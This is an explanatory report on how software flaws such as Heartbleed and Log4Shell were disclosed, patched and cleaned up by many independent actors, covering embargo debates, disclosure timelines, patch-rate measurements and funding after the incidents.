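# How Heartbleed, Log4Shell and other critical software flaws were handled with no one in command

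## How a software flaw gets fixed when nobody is in charge

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading other people's data or running commands on their machines. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects a computer only once somebody installs it there. Many people are involved from the time someone notices a flaw until the last operator installs the patch, and most of them do not work for one another. Volunteers write much of the code, companies sell products that contain it, government teams relay warnings, and independent researchers look for flaws. For most widely used software, nobody can order all of them to act. The well-documented cases run from Heartbleed, an encryption library flaw that became public in 2014,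 to the flaws that researchers found with AI in 2026.

### Why the authors cannot warn their users

Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. For common jobs they take a library, a ready-made piece of code, and build it in. Many libraries are open source: anyone may read the code, copy it and put it in a product without paying or registering. Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep a record of their own activity, is a good example of how far this goes. Developers have built it into thousands of other software packages, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). (The US government set up the Board to study major security incidents.)

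A hospital might buy a booking system built with a reporting tool that was itself built with Log4j. Nobody at the hospital chose Log4j, and possibly nobody there has heard of it. The volunteers who maintain Log4j don't know that the hospital uses it, because they have no customers and so no customer list. When they learn of a flaw, they cannot privately warn the people at risk and can only announce it publicly, which also alerts attackers.

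A hospital also has trouble finding Log4j in its own systems, because common scanning tools often miss a library that sits several layers down inside another product. Some organisations keep software bills of materials, which list the components of each program and in theory could show within minutes where Log4j is present. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups that represent organisations already using these lists, and none reported having found Log4j that way. The lists varied in format and often left out version numbers.

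### From discovery to cleanup

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated responses to flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In practice, a period of secrecy often overlaps the middle phases, and a cleanup follows deployment if attackers got in.

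A researcher auditing the code for pay or for fun may find the flaw, but a criminal or an intelligence service may find it first and keep it secret. Someone who wants it fixed reports it privately to the vendor or, for an open-source project, to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after the code and decide what goes into it. Reports can go to the wrong address or contain too little detail to act on. *Security bugs*, the reporting rules for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), requires an exact version number and a way to reproduce the problem. Even so, the kernel's developers find that most reports to their security team are about ordinary bugs.

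If the vendor does not answer, or if the same flaw is in many companies' products, a coordinator can step in. CERT/CC does this, as do many national and company response teams (CERTs or CSIRTs), which relay warnings and help others handle flaws. Older guidelines did not fit flaws shared by many companies well because they mostly assumed one finder and one vendor. FIRST, an international confederation of response teams, had to issue new ones for cases with many parties, as PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reported.

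While the maintainers check the report and work on a patch, the people who know about the flaw may agree to an embargo, which means saying nothing about it until a set date. For Linux flaws, they may also tell the distributions, organisations such as Debian and Red Hat that package open-source software and deliver updates to users. Twenty distributions have people on a private mailing list run by Openwall, a security project. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes there to 14 days and calls fewer than 7 preferable. According to Openwall's statistics, its private lists received 139 reports from January to October 2026, and the median embargo lasted 6.73 days (the mean was 8.62). Openwall counts an embargo from when the distributions hear of a flaw, and the maintainers may have known about it for much longer.

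Embargoes sometimes break early. In May 2026, two Linux flaws became public within four hours of reaching the list, although the plan was to keep them private for about five days. The report kept private longest in the same table, for almost 58 days, concerned start-up software, and somebody eventually published it under the heading "AI slop".

Maintainers write the patch, sometimes with the finder's help. If they work in secret, the few people involved can test less and may overlook legitimate uses that the fix will break. The Linux kernel's developers give this as their reason for handling most bugs in public. But many open-source projects develop in the open, so an attacker who watches the code can see a security change before users can install it. Attackers can also find flaws in closed software by studying its updates after release. In May 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure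 Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers had worked out flaws in VMware products from their updates within 48 hours of release.

The vendor, the finder or a coordinator then publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy, usually with a CVE identifier, the standard public number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The advisory or a public database may add a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains and which runs up to 10.0. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the Log4j flaw the maximum score because an attack was simple, needed no account on the target system and needed no action from its user. Such a score describes the flaw in general. It does not reflect whether a particular organisation has exposed the software to the internet, what the affected machine does, or whether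 anyone is attacking it, so two flaws with the same score can differ greatly in urgency.

The number of actors grows sharply when it is time to install a patch. CERT/CC's table of roles lists vendors and coordinators in nearly every phase, but for deployment it lists only the "deployer", meaning whoever runs the affected system. That can be a bank with a full security department or a dentist with a server in a cupboard. Deployers may not know they have the software, or may be waiting for a product's maker to pass on the patch. Some delay because a hurried update can take down a working system. During the Log4j response, many organisations protected themselves temporarily by deleting the vulnerable component, blocking outgoing connections or unplugging machines. Others used a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website and can block known attacks before anyone patches the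 site itself.

Content-delivery companies such as Cloudflare carry traffic for many websites and can switch on such a filter for all of them at once. Cloud companies, which run computers for others, can patch the layers they manage. Neither can repair software that a customer runs in its own building. The systems that remain vulnerable after weeks, months or years are called the unpatched tail.

A patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. Operators who were exposed have to search their records for signs of a break-in, replace passwords and keys, and sometimes rebuild machines. Outsiders see this stage least. The Board found that many organisations did not collect information on attacks through Log4j and that most reporting was voluntary, so nobody could say with authority how many break-ins there had been.

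### Who can compel whom

Few of the people and groups involved in fixing a flaw can tell others what to do, and none can direct everyone. A maintainer decides what goes into one project but has no say over who installs it. The kernel's security team describes itself as "not a formal body", which is why it cannot sign a non-disclosure agreement. Openwall can set terms, but only for those who want early warning from it. A member that leaks must admit it immediately, investigate and report back, and a distribution that wants to join must show a record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public.

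The numbering system works in a similar way. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describe a "voluntary, international, community-driven effort". The programme authorises organisations to assign CVE identifiers, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 such organisations from 42 countries in 2026. They include software companies, open-source foundations, research firms and national response teams. If one seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, the programme's board may take away its right to assign numbers. The programme does not require any particular policy on when to make a flaw public. It depends on US government money, which turned out to be a weakness.

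Governments have some real but limited powers. CISA can issue binding orders to US federal civilian agencies. In 2021 it started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and gave agencies deadlines for patching them. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out that agencies faced no penalties for missing those deadlines. A directive in June 2026 cut the time to three days for the most dangerous cases, in which an exposed system has a flaw that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. Agencies have 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines, according to Smith's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026). The directive does not apply directly to federal contractors, according to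 the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), or to private hospitals.

Other rules require companies to report flaws to the state. In China, makers of network products must tell a ministry about flaws in those products within two days of discovery. In the EU, manufacturers' duty to notify authorities starts on 11 September 2026, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Regulators can also threaten legal action, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in January 2022 against companies that neglected Log4j and exposed consumers' data. The Board heard anecdotally that this prompted a good deal of patching.

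The most effective power is probably the ability to update software automatically. A company whose product updates itself can repair millions of machines without asking their owners, but Log4j's maintainers and most other library authors have no way to do this.

### The argument over secrecy

Coordinated disclosure means first privately telling the people who can fix a flaw and then, by agreement, telling the public. If everyone learns of a flaw on the day it is found, attackers can start exploiting it immediately, while defenders have no fix to install. Private disclosure gives defenders a head start, which is useful as long as attackers don't already know about the flaw.

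Embargoes disadvantage anyone who isn't told about a flaw early. Members of Openwall's list are not allowed to warn their own customers, or even to give them a fix without explaining it. A distribution that merely rebuilds another's software has to make a special case for joining. For some flaws, so many people would need early notice that keeping the secret would be hopeless. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit home of Log4j, decided against an embargo in 2021 for that reason.

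Even insiders disagree about the rules. The kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for 7 days, or exceptionally 14, counting from when the fix exists. Openwall counts from the first message to its list, whether or not a fix exists, so the kernel's developers ask finders not to contact the distributions until a fix has been accepted. In *Re: linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023), the Openwall developer Solar Designer quotes Johannes Segitz of the Linux company SUSE, who complained that the 14-day cap leads people to share information through other channels and tell the list only at a late stage. Segitz also granted that keeping a secret for any length of time is hard.

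Linux has a second tradition, which *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) calls "bugs are bugs", of fixing a mistake quickly and in public without mentioning that it matters for security. Attackers may not notice the fix among thousands of other changes. The essay describes how this failed in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in Linux, explained its security implications to a closed group and published only the fix. Someone noticed the change, worked out the implications and published them, which ended the embargo. Kuan-Ting Chen had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim.

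The case for an embargo depends on how soon someone else is likely to find the same flaw. A 90-day embargo does little harm if a second discovery is unlikely within three months, but if one comes the same afternoon, the embargo mostly keeps the secret from defenders. AI tools have pushed opinion towards expecting quick rediscovery, because many people now point similar tools at the same code. Under the Linux kernel's rules, anyone who found a bug with AI help should treat it as already public, since such bugs surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day". The kernel team gives no count, but other teams that receive many reports have had the same experience. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Coopersmith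 (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, lists the kernel's developers and the makers of several internet address servers among those who doubt that embargoes on such reports still make sense.

*Revised disclosure delay*, from CPANSec, the security group for the Perl programming language, calls immediate publication unfair to volunteers who maintain projects in their spare time, and delay unfair to users whom attackers may already be targeting. The group sees opinion settling on a delay of about 14 days. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, rejected immediate disclosure as unkind to maintainers but cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. Both groups have moved towards shorter periods of secrecy.

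### Four intervals

Four stretches of time measure how fast a response went.

| Interval | Start and end | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | From the day someone finds the flaw to the day they tell the vendor | Often only the finder knows the first date, and there may be an earlier finder who never told anyone |
| Report to patch | From the first private report to the day the project publishes the patch for users | The fix may sit in public code for days before that, and a distribution may deliver it later |
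| Patch to first exploitation | From that publication to the first attack anyone observed | The figure is negative if attacks came first, and researchers' scans can look like attacks |
| Patch to wide installation | From that publication until most vulnerable systems have the patch | The tail may never reach zero, so the useful figure is the share still vulnerable on a given date |

The outcome depends on which of the last two intervals is shorter. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit and most operators install the patch in two, the response worked, even if it looked untidy. If attackers need a day, even an excellent patch arrives too late for most systems, and only a stopgap or luck protects them.

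People who debate AI governance look at this record because some of them expect many independent actors, with nobody in command, to respond fast enough to a dangerous development in AI. Software flaws have repeatedly prompted that kind of response, in public and on known dates.

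## Heartbleed, 2014: two discoveries, a broken embargo and a fast but partial repair

OpenSSL is an open-source library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic. In 2014 a large share of the web relied on it for HTTPS, the encrypted connections that browsers mark with a padlock, and many mail servers, printers and firewalls used it too. On 7 April 2014 the project announced a flaw that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a vulnerable server's memory. Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently, and Codenomicon had already named it Heartbleed. Two days after the announcement, researchers were scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, so good measurements exist for most of the response.

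### The bug, and why a patch was not enough

OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end of a connection is still there. It sends a short message and a number stating its length, and the other machine sends the message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive that byte followed by nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. The attacker could not choose what came back but could repeat the request, and the replies might eventually contain passwords, other people's messages or the server's private key.

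The fix was a check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its real length. No setting turned the heartbeat feature off, so operators who could not install the fix at once had to rebuild OpenSSL without the feature. Most websites had never needed it, because its designers intended it mainly for a different kind of connection. The flaw had been in OpenSSL's releases since March 2012, and OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeat messages, so operators could not look back to see whether anyone had used the flaw against them.

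The private key was the worst thing to lose. An HTTPS site proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. Only the site should hold the matching private key. A thief with a copy could pose as the site even after the patch, and on many sites could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier. So operators had to make a new key, get a certificate for it, and ask the authority to revoke the old certificate, which means publishing a notice that browsers should stop accepting it. According to Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited*, a certificate in 2014 could be valid for five years, so a stolen key could stay useful for a long time.

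### Who knew, and when

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed most of the dates below in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), the main study of the response. The exact times for 3 April and 7 April come mostly from posts that people who handled the flaw made to oss-security, a public mailing list.

| Date in 2014 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March or earlier | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw; Google writes a patch and starts fixing its own servers |
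| 31 March | Cloudflare patches after a private tip |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL |
| 3 April, about 06:30 | Codenomicon finds the flaw, and five hours later reports it to NCSC-FI, Finland's national response team |
| 4 April | Akamai, which like Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, patches after a private tip |
| 7 April, 06:10 | Red Hat alerts the Linux distributions' private mailing list, without details |
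| 7 April, about 15:30 | NCSC-FI tells OpenSSL |
| 7 April, 17:27 or 17:49 (accounts differ) | OpenSSL publishes the patched version |
| 8 April, 15:18 | Researchers record the first attempt to exploit the flaw |

The date of Google's discovery is less certain than most accounts suggest. An investigation by the Australian publisher Fairfax Media, which the Illawarra Mercury carried, found logs showing that Google wrote its patch on 21 March. Google would not say when it had found the flaw, and its own sources said only that the discovery came no earlier than 1 March.

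Codenomicon's discovery is dated both 2 and 3 April because of the time difference between California and Finland. Jussi Eronen of NCSC-FI wrote that the company found the flaw at around 09:30 Finnish time on 3 April, while developing new features for its testing tools. That was 23:30 on 2 April in California. According to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, a post by bennyboy64 on the news site Slashdot, the Sydney Morning Herald gave the time as 23:30 Pacific time on 3 April, a day late.

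There was also confusion about who had tipped off Cloudflare. Kurt Seifried, a participant on the mailing list, took Cloudflare's announcement to mean that the Finns had done it. Eronen replied that Codenomicon had told only NCSC-FI, and that NCSC-FI had told only OpenSSL. The dates support this, since Cloudflare patched three days before Codenomicon found anything. Vincent Danen of Red Hat added that OpenSSL had not told Cloudflare either. This suggests that Google did. Mark Cox of OpenSSL told Fairfax that when Google reported the flaw on 1 April, it said it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo". Google declined to name them.

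### How the embargo ended

OpenSSL had the report for five days before it involved the distributions. Red Hat, which OpenSSL had informed, wrote to the distributions' private mailing list early on 7 April and offered details to anyone who asked. The plan was to publish on 9 April. Several accounts list Debian among those warned early, but Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian's security team said the message contained no details, and apologised that his team had not been around that Monday morning to help.

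Then the Finnish report arrived, and about two hours later OpenSSL published. As Seifried understood it, OpenSSL reasoned that if two groups had found the flaw independently and could both reproduce it, attackers probably had it too.

Eronen disagreed. He told Fairfax that OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret after the second report, because many websites would then have patched before the announcement, though he granted that leaks become more likely as more people know. By then Google, Cloudflare, Akamai, Facebook, Red Hat, several distributions, Codenomicon and the Finnish government knew about the flaw. Codenomicon had registered heartbleed.com on 5 April, as Solar Designer pointed out on the mailing list, and the site went live less than two hours after OpenSSL's release.

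OpenSSL's decision was defensible given what it knew that afternoon, but there had been an avoidable delay earlier. NCSC-FI had Codenomicon's report on 3 April and spent several days reproducing the flaw and writing it up before contacting OpenSSL, which had known since 1 April. It also asked CERT/CC for a CVE identifier for "a critical issue in OpenSSL" but gave no details. Nobody was responsible for noticing that two groups were handling the same undisclosed flaw. If NCSC-FI had sent OpenSSL a two-line warning on 3 April, both sides would have learned of the double discovery four days sooner and had time to prepare the distributions.

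Codenomicon found the flaw about two weeks after Google, and such coincidences are fairly common. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that other people independently rediscover 12.7% of flaws, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The risk is therefore highest in the early weeks, when maintainers most need secrecy.

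AI has made it cheaper for a second party to find the same flaw. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers gave three publicly available models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, at a total cost of about $61. Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. A second finder used to be someone like Codenomicon's engineers, who were building their own test tools. Now that an attempt costs a few dollars, a mediocre hit rate matters less.

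OpenSSL was quick, publishing its fix six days after Google's report. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, looked at 1,417 flaws that researchers had reported to vendors through the Zero Day Initiative. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Heartbleed was an easy case in one respect, because the fix was simple and Google had already written one.

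### Favourites, or the right people first?

Facebook, Akamai and Cloudflare knew about the flaw before the public did, but Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Ubuntu (a widely used Linux distribution) and Australia's national response team did not. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told Fairfax that Google's conduct was "quite unethical" and that the company should have gone straight to OpenSSL instead of "leaking to ... their friends". An unnamed person at a large distribution said that vendors should have had at least three days' notice, and ideally seven.

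Others saw little to complain about. Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, thought it reasonable of Google to fix its own servers first, and doubted that 11 more days mattered much for a flaw that was already two years old. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, pointed out that Google had many servers to patch. Cloudflare's *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities* called the company's early notice "a successful example of what is called responsible disclosure".

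The best argument for telling Cloudflare and Akamai early is that each company could protect all the websites behind it with its own patch, and only a few people had to keep the secret. The argument is weaker for the rest of the list, which left out Yahoo and Ubuntu. Yahoo, then the fourth most popular site in the world, was still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement, and exploit attempts had already begun. Ubuntu's security updates usually install themselves, so a few days' notice could have protected a great many machines. The choice seems to have depended on who knew whom. People close to security circles in Silicon Valley told Fairfax that Facebook and Cloudflare talked regularly with Google's security engineers.

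Gray defended this approach. Groups that get advance notice "always leak like sieves", he said, and the networks that keep secrets are small and rest on personal trust. He is probably right about leaks, but telling only people one trusts personally favours companies whose engineers already know one another. The order of events is harder to excuse. Cloudflare had patched by 31 March, but OpenSSL, the only project that could publish a fix for everyone, did not hear of the flaw until 1 April.

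### How fast people patched

Nobody had scanned for the flaw before the announcement, so Durumeric and colleagues estimated how many sites had been vulnerable, using the HTTPS sites among the million most popular as ranked by the traffic-ranking company Alexa. Two days after disclosure, 60% of these sites supported the heartbeat feature, and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected, which gives an upper bound of about 55%. The lower bound came from earlier survey data on newer encryption versions, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat feature. About a third of sites supported these versions, and 73% of that third ran affected software, which gives 24%. Codenomicon's figure of 66% was simply the combined market share of two web server programs.

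At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable. Only five still were 22 hours after disclosure, and none were after 48 hours. The researchers' first scan of the million most popular sites, on 9 April, found 11.5% of HTTPS sites still vulnerable. Based on their starting estimate, operators had fixed between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites in two days, without anyone ordering them to.

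Patching then slowed. By 4 June the share still vulnerable had fallen to 3.1%, with most of the decline in the first two weeks. Across the whole public internet, the vulnerable share of HTTPS servers fell from 6.0% to 1.9%. Both sets of figures are slightly low because the scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines when connections timed out. Even so, vulnerable systems persisted for less time than they did after Log4Shell in 2021.

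Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, held 57% of the vulnerable servers in the 9 April scan but only 8.6% of all HTTPS servers. Between 22 and 23 April the vulnerable share of the whole internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because three or four hosting companies patched their machines. One of them, Minotavar Computers, had accounted for 18.5% of all the vulnerable servers. Contacting a few hosting companies directly in the first week might have achieved as much as a great deal of publicity.

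Some devices were hard to repair. The researchers identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, including printers, security cameras, office firewalls and a till system for pizza restaurants. Three days after disclosure, 48% of the relays in Tor, a volunteer network for anonymous browsing, were still vulnerable.

It is harder to say whether attackers knew of the flaw before it was disclosed. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from three research networks and from a decoy server on Amazon's cloud, and found no exploit attempt before 7 April. That is good evidence that nobody was scanning widely during the periods they checked. But the recordings covered only a few months of the two years the flaw had existed, and a careful attacker with a short list of targets would not have appeared in them. Fairfax reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital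 rights group, had information suggesting exploitation in one case as early as November 2013. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for two years, which the agency denied.

The first attempt after disclosure came within 21 and a half hours, from a computer at the University of Latvia. The researchers counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources by the end of April, about two thirds of them from two public services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable. Seven sources extracted data from 12 real machines. These numbers are small, but they come from only three networks. Most of the biggest sites had patched before the first attempt, though 11.5% of sites were still vulnerable on 9 April.

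### The step most operators skipped

Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched within a month of disclosure, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. These figures cover only slower operators, since the most diligent had probably patched and replaced everything before the first scan.

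Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, studied a broader group. From weekly scans of the internet between October 2013 and April 2014, they picked out 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular sites. A server running OpenSSL offers a recognisable combination of features, which they used to work out which servers had been vulnerable before their owners patched them. They tested the method on servers that earlier scans had found to be vulnerable, and it identified 98% of them.

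Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen. Three weeks after the announcement, operators had replaced 27% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. In 60% of the replacements made because of Heartbleed, operators left the old certificate valid, so anyone who had stolen its key could still impersonate the site. Of these replacements, 4.1% reused the old key, compared with 14% among the slower sites. Revocations dropped every weekend, even the first one after the announcement.

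Replacing a certificate took more work than patching. A distribution could deliver the patch automatically, but an operator had to ask the certificate authority, often by hand, to issue a new certificate and revoke the old one. StartCom issued certificates for free but charged to revoke them. When Cloudflare revoked all its customers' certificates, one authority's published revocation list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated the cost of sending that list to browsers at about $400,000 a month.

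A comparison with a 2008 flaw suggests another reason why operators were slow to replace certificates. A mistake in Debian's version of OpenSSL had made its keys guessable, so every affected key was certainly unsafe. Operators patched Heartbleed faster than that flaw but replaced certificates more slowly. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that operators did not think the mere possibility of key theft justified the work of replacing certificates.

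### An email that worked

Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tried to warn operators directly. A scan on 24 April had found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The researchers excluded embedded devices, 56% of the total, because their owners probably had no way to patch them yet. They also excluded machines listed under Amazon and RIPE, the European registry of internet addresses, because neither ran the machines itself. For each of the roughly 150,000 remaining machines, they looked up the network's published address for reporting abuse.

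They then split the contacts at random into two groups. The first, of 2,308 contacts, got an email on 28 April that listed their vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide. The second got the same email on 7 May and served as a control group until then. Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had begun patching, against 10.8% of the second. After eight days, the shares were 39.5% and 26.8%, which gives the study's headline figure of 47% more patching.

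A contact counted as "patching" if it had fixed at least one machine on its list, so the figure measures how many operators started, not how many machines were repaired. Even in the group that got the email first, 60% had fixed nothing after eight days. The experiment clearly shows that the email made people act sooner, but it doesn't show how many operators would never have acted without one, because the second group also got the email eventually and caught up at around 57%.

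All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and done something about it, so lack of awareness was not the obstacle. Their most common explanations were that they did not control the vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them. The email gave them a list of specific machines. More than three quarters of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those had patched something within three weeks. Two people replied to question whether the scan was legal.

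A university team with a scanner and a mailing script, and no authority over anybody, measurably sped up the repair. Few interventions on record for software flaws have taken so little effort, and this one came three weeks late only because it was nobody's job. The researchers themselves noted that Heartbleed was famous, and that an email about an obscure flaw might well have gone unread.

### What changed afterwards

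OpenSSL secured a large part of the web. Before Heartbleed, it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had no full-time developers, no policy for handling flaws and a backlog of almost 1,500 unanswered issues, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). In the week after the flaw was announced, it collected about $9,000, mostly from individuals. Steve Marquess, who ran the project's foundation, said the project needed money for half a dozen full-time employees and had one, ITPro reported in *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

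The companies that depended on OpenSSL then funded it through the Linux Foundation. The foundation's new Core Infrastructure Initiative raised $5.5 million from firms including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, according to eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later*. The Linux Foundation announced that the first round of money went to OpenSSL and two other widely used projects, one for setting computers' clocks and one for logging in to remote machines. OpenSSL's share paid for two full-time developers for three years and a security audit. The funding also made possible the team's first in-person meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

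Walden found that by the end of 2016 the number of code changes per month had tripled and the project had found and fixed 91 flaws. It had recorded 66 flaws in the roughly 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after. Walden reads the lower count before Heartbleed as a sign that few people had been looking, which seems right. The large changes to the code began only in February 2015, because the team spent the first ten months recruiting, writing policies and planning. Walden could not separate the effect of the money from that of the attention, since both arrived at once. Only one developer agreed to an interview.

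The OpenSSL project had known that the Core Infrastructure Initiative's support would be temporary. OpenSSL (2023) describes several attempts to replace it, including sponsorship and payment for particular features, none of which brought in reliable income. Since 2020 most of the project's money has come from support contracts, mainly with companies that need help with old versions or with government certification. In 2023 about 70 contracts paid for eight full-time staff. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the project's commercial half, reported that all its 2025 revenue came from such contracts and that it roughly broke even. According to OpenSSL (2026), the project's two organisations made 62.5% of that year's code changes and unaffiliated individuals made 24.6%.

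OpenSSL's sale of support reopened the argument about early warning. In September 2014 the project had adopted a policy of giving operating system makers a few days' notice of serious flaws so that they could test the fix and prepare updates. The Register (2014) reported that recipients could not advertise this as a competitive advantage. The policy also said, "You can not pay us to get security patches in advance". OpenSSL's *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018) quotes that sentence and asks whether to drop it. The project removed it that May, saying that it had no plans to offer paid early access. Two years later, OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) announced that the project might give premium support customers advance notice. It explained that a few such companies could help test fixes, and that telling many more would raise the risk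 of leaks. The project kept its embargoes to seven days or less. Under this published policy, some companies can now buy the early warning that Cloudflare got through personal contacts in 2014.

OpenSSL's finances recovered because it was famous and had something to sell. Most open-source projects have neither advantage. Alpha-Omega, a later Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on critical software, spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in a year, according to FOSS Force (2026). The foundation reports hundreds of thousands of widely used components with serious security or maintenance problems.

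## Log4Shell, 2021: a flaw buried in software whose owners did not know they had it

Researchers could measure the repair of Heartbleed because a scan from outside showed which servers had the flaw. Log4j, the Java logging library, was much harder to detect inside the products that contained it. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, soon called Log4Shell, that could let an attacker run code in a program containing the library by sending it a piece of text. Thousands of organisations had to find out whether they had the library before they could patch anything.

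### A log that followed instructions

Log4j wrote events such as failed logins to a log. If a message contained a marker in a special format, Log4j replaced the marker with a value it looked up, such as the name of the machine.

In July 2013 a member of the public asked the project to let these lookups use JNDI, and sent in the code to do it. JNDI is a standard part of Java that fetches things by name from a directory, which may be on another computer. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the requested feature was meant to make it easier to store and retrieve data. The project's volunteers reviewed the code, accepted it on 18 July and included it in the general release of Log4j 2 in 2014.

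This feature was dangerous because Log4j already looked for markers in everything it logged, including text from strangers, such as a username typed into a login form. With JNDI, a marker could contain the address of any computer, and that computer's reply could lead Java to load and run code. An attacker who got a marker with his own server's address into someone's log could therefore make the victim's machine contact that server and run the code it supplied.

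Log4j's developers said that automated security testing would have missed the flaw but that an extensive audit might have found it. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who knew the security implications of JNDI could have found it in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers demonstrated how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, which Log4j had offered since 2014. Other researchers published related work in 2017 and 2019, but no one reported the connection to the project until five years after the Black Hat talk.

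Log4j was popular because nearly every program needs a log and few developers want to write their own logging code. It was free, simple and came from the Apache Software Foundation, which had a good reputation. Developers downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, which made it only the 252nd most downloaded component. By mid-December, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it.

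### Sixteen days from report to release

The Board pieced together these dates from emails, public code records and interviews.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, emails the Apache Software Foundation a description of the flaw and a working demonstration |
| 29 and 30 November | Two proposed changes appear on the project's public code site |
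| 1 December | The earliest known use of the flaw begins and continues for two days |
| 5 December | The project accepts the fix into its public code |
| 6 December | The project marks a release candidate, a near-final version for testing |
| 9 December | The Alibaba engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service |
| 10 December | Apache publishes version 2.15.0 and the CVE identifier |
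| 14 December | Version 2.16.0 fixes a second flaw |
| 18 December | Version 2.17.0 fixes another |
| 28 December | Version 2.17.1 fixes another |

Apache took 16 days to get from the report to a patch, slower than OpenSSL with Heartbleed but much faster than most vendors.

Apache had good reason to rule out an embargo, but the way it handled the fix had the drawbacks of both secrecy and openness. From 29 November, anyone watching the code could see the developers changing how lookups worked. An expert could have guessed the problem from the title of the second proposal, "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI". (LDAP is a common way to access a directory on another computer.) But users had no advisory and no finished version to install, and the release candidate of 6 December also came without a warning.

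The WeChat post came from BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, and included a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit. The post analysed the release candidate, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from that code. BoundaryX did not answer the Board's questions, and the Board could not confirm the theory. Reports of attacks then appeared on Twitter, and Apache released the fix earlier than planned.

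The Board later recommended that projects treat any visible security fix, even in a release candidate, as a public disclosure and publish an advisory alongside it. Under that rule Apache would have warned everyone on 29 November, 11 days before a fixed version was ready to install. Operators could still have applied the stopgaps that many used later. Apache could instead have written the fix in private and published everything at once, with less testing. Either course would probably have been better than what happened, which gave early notice only to people who read code changes.

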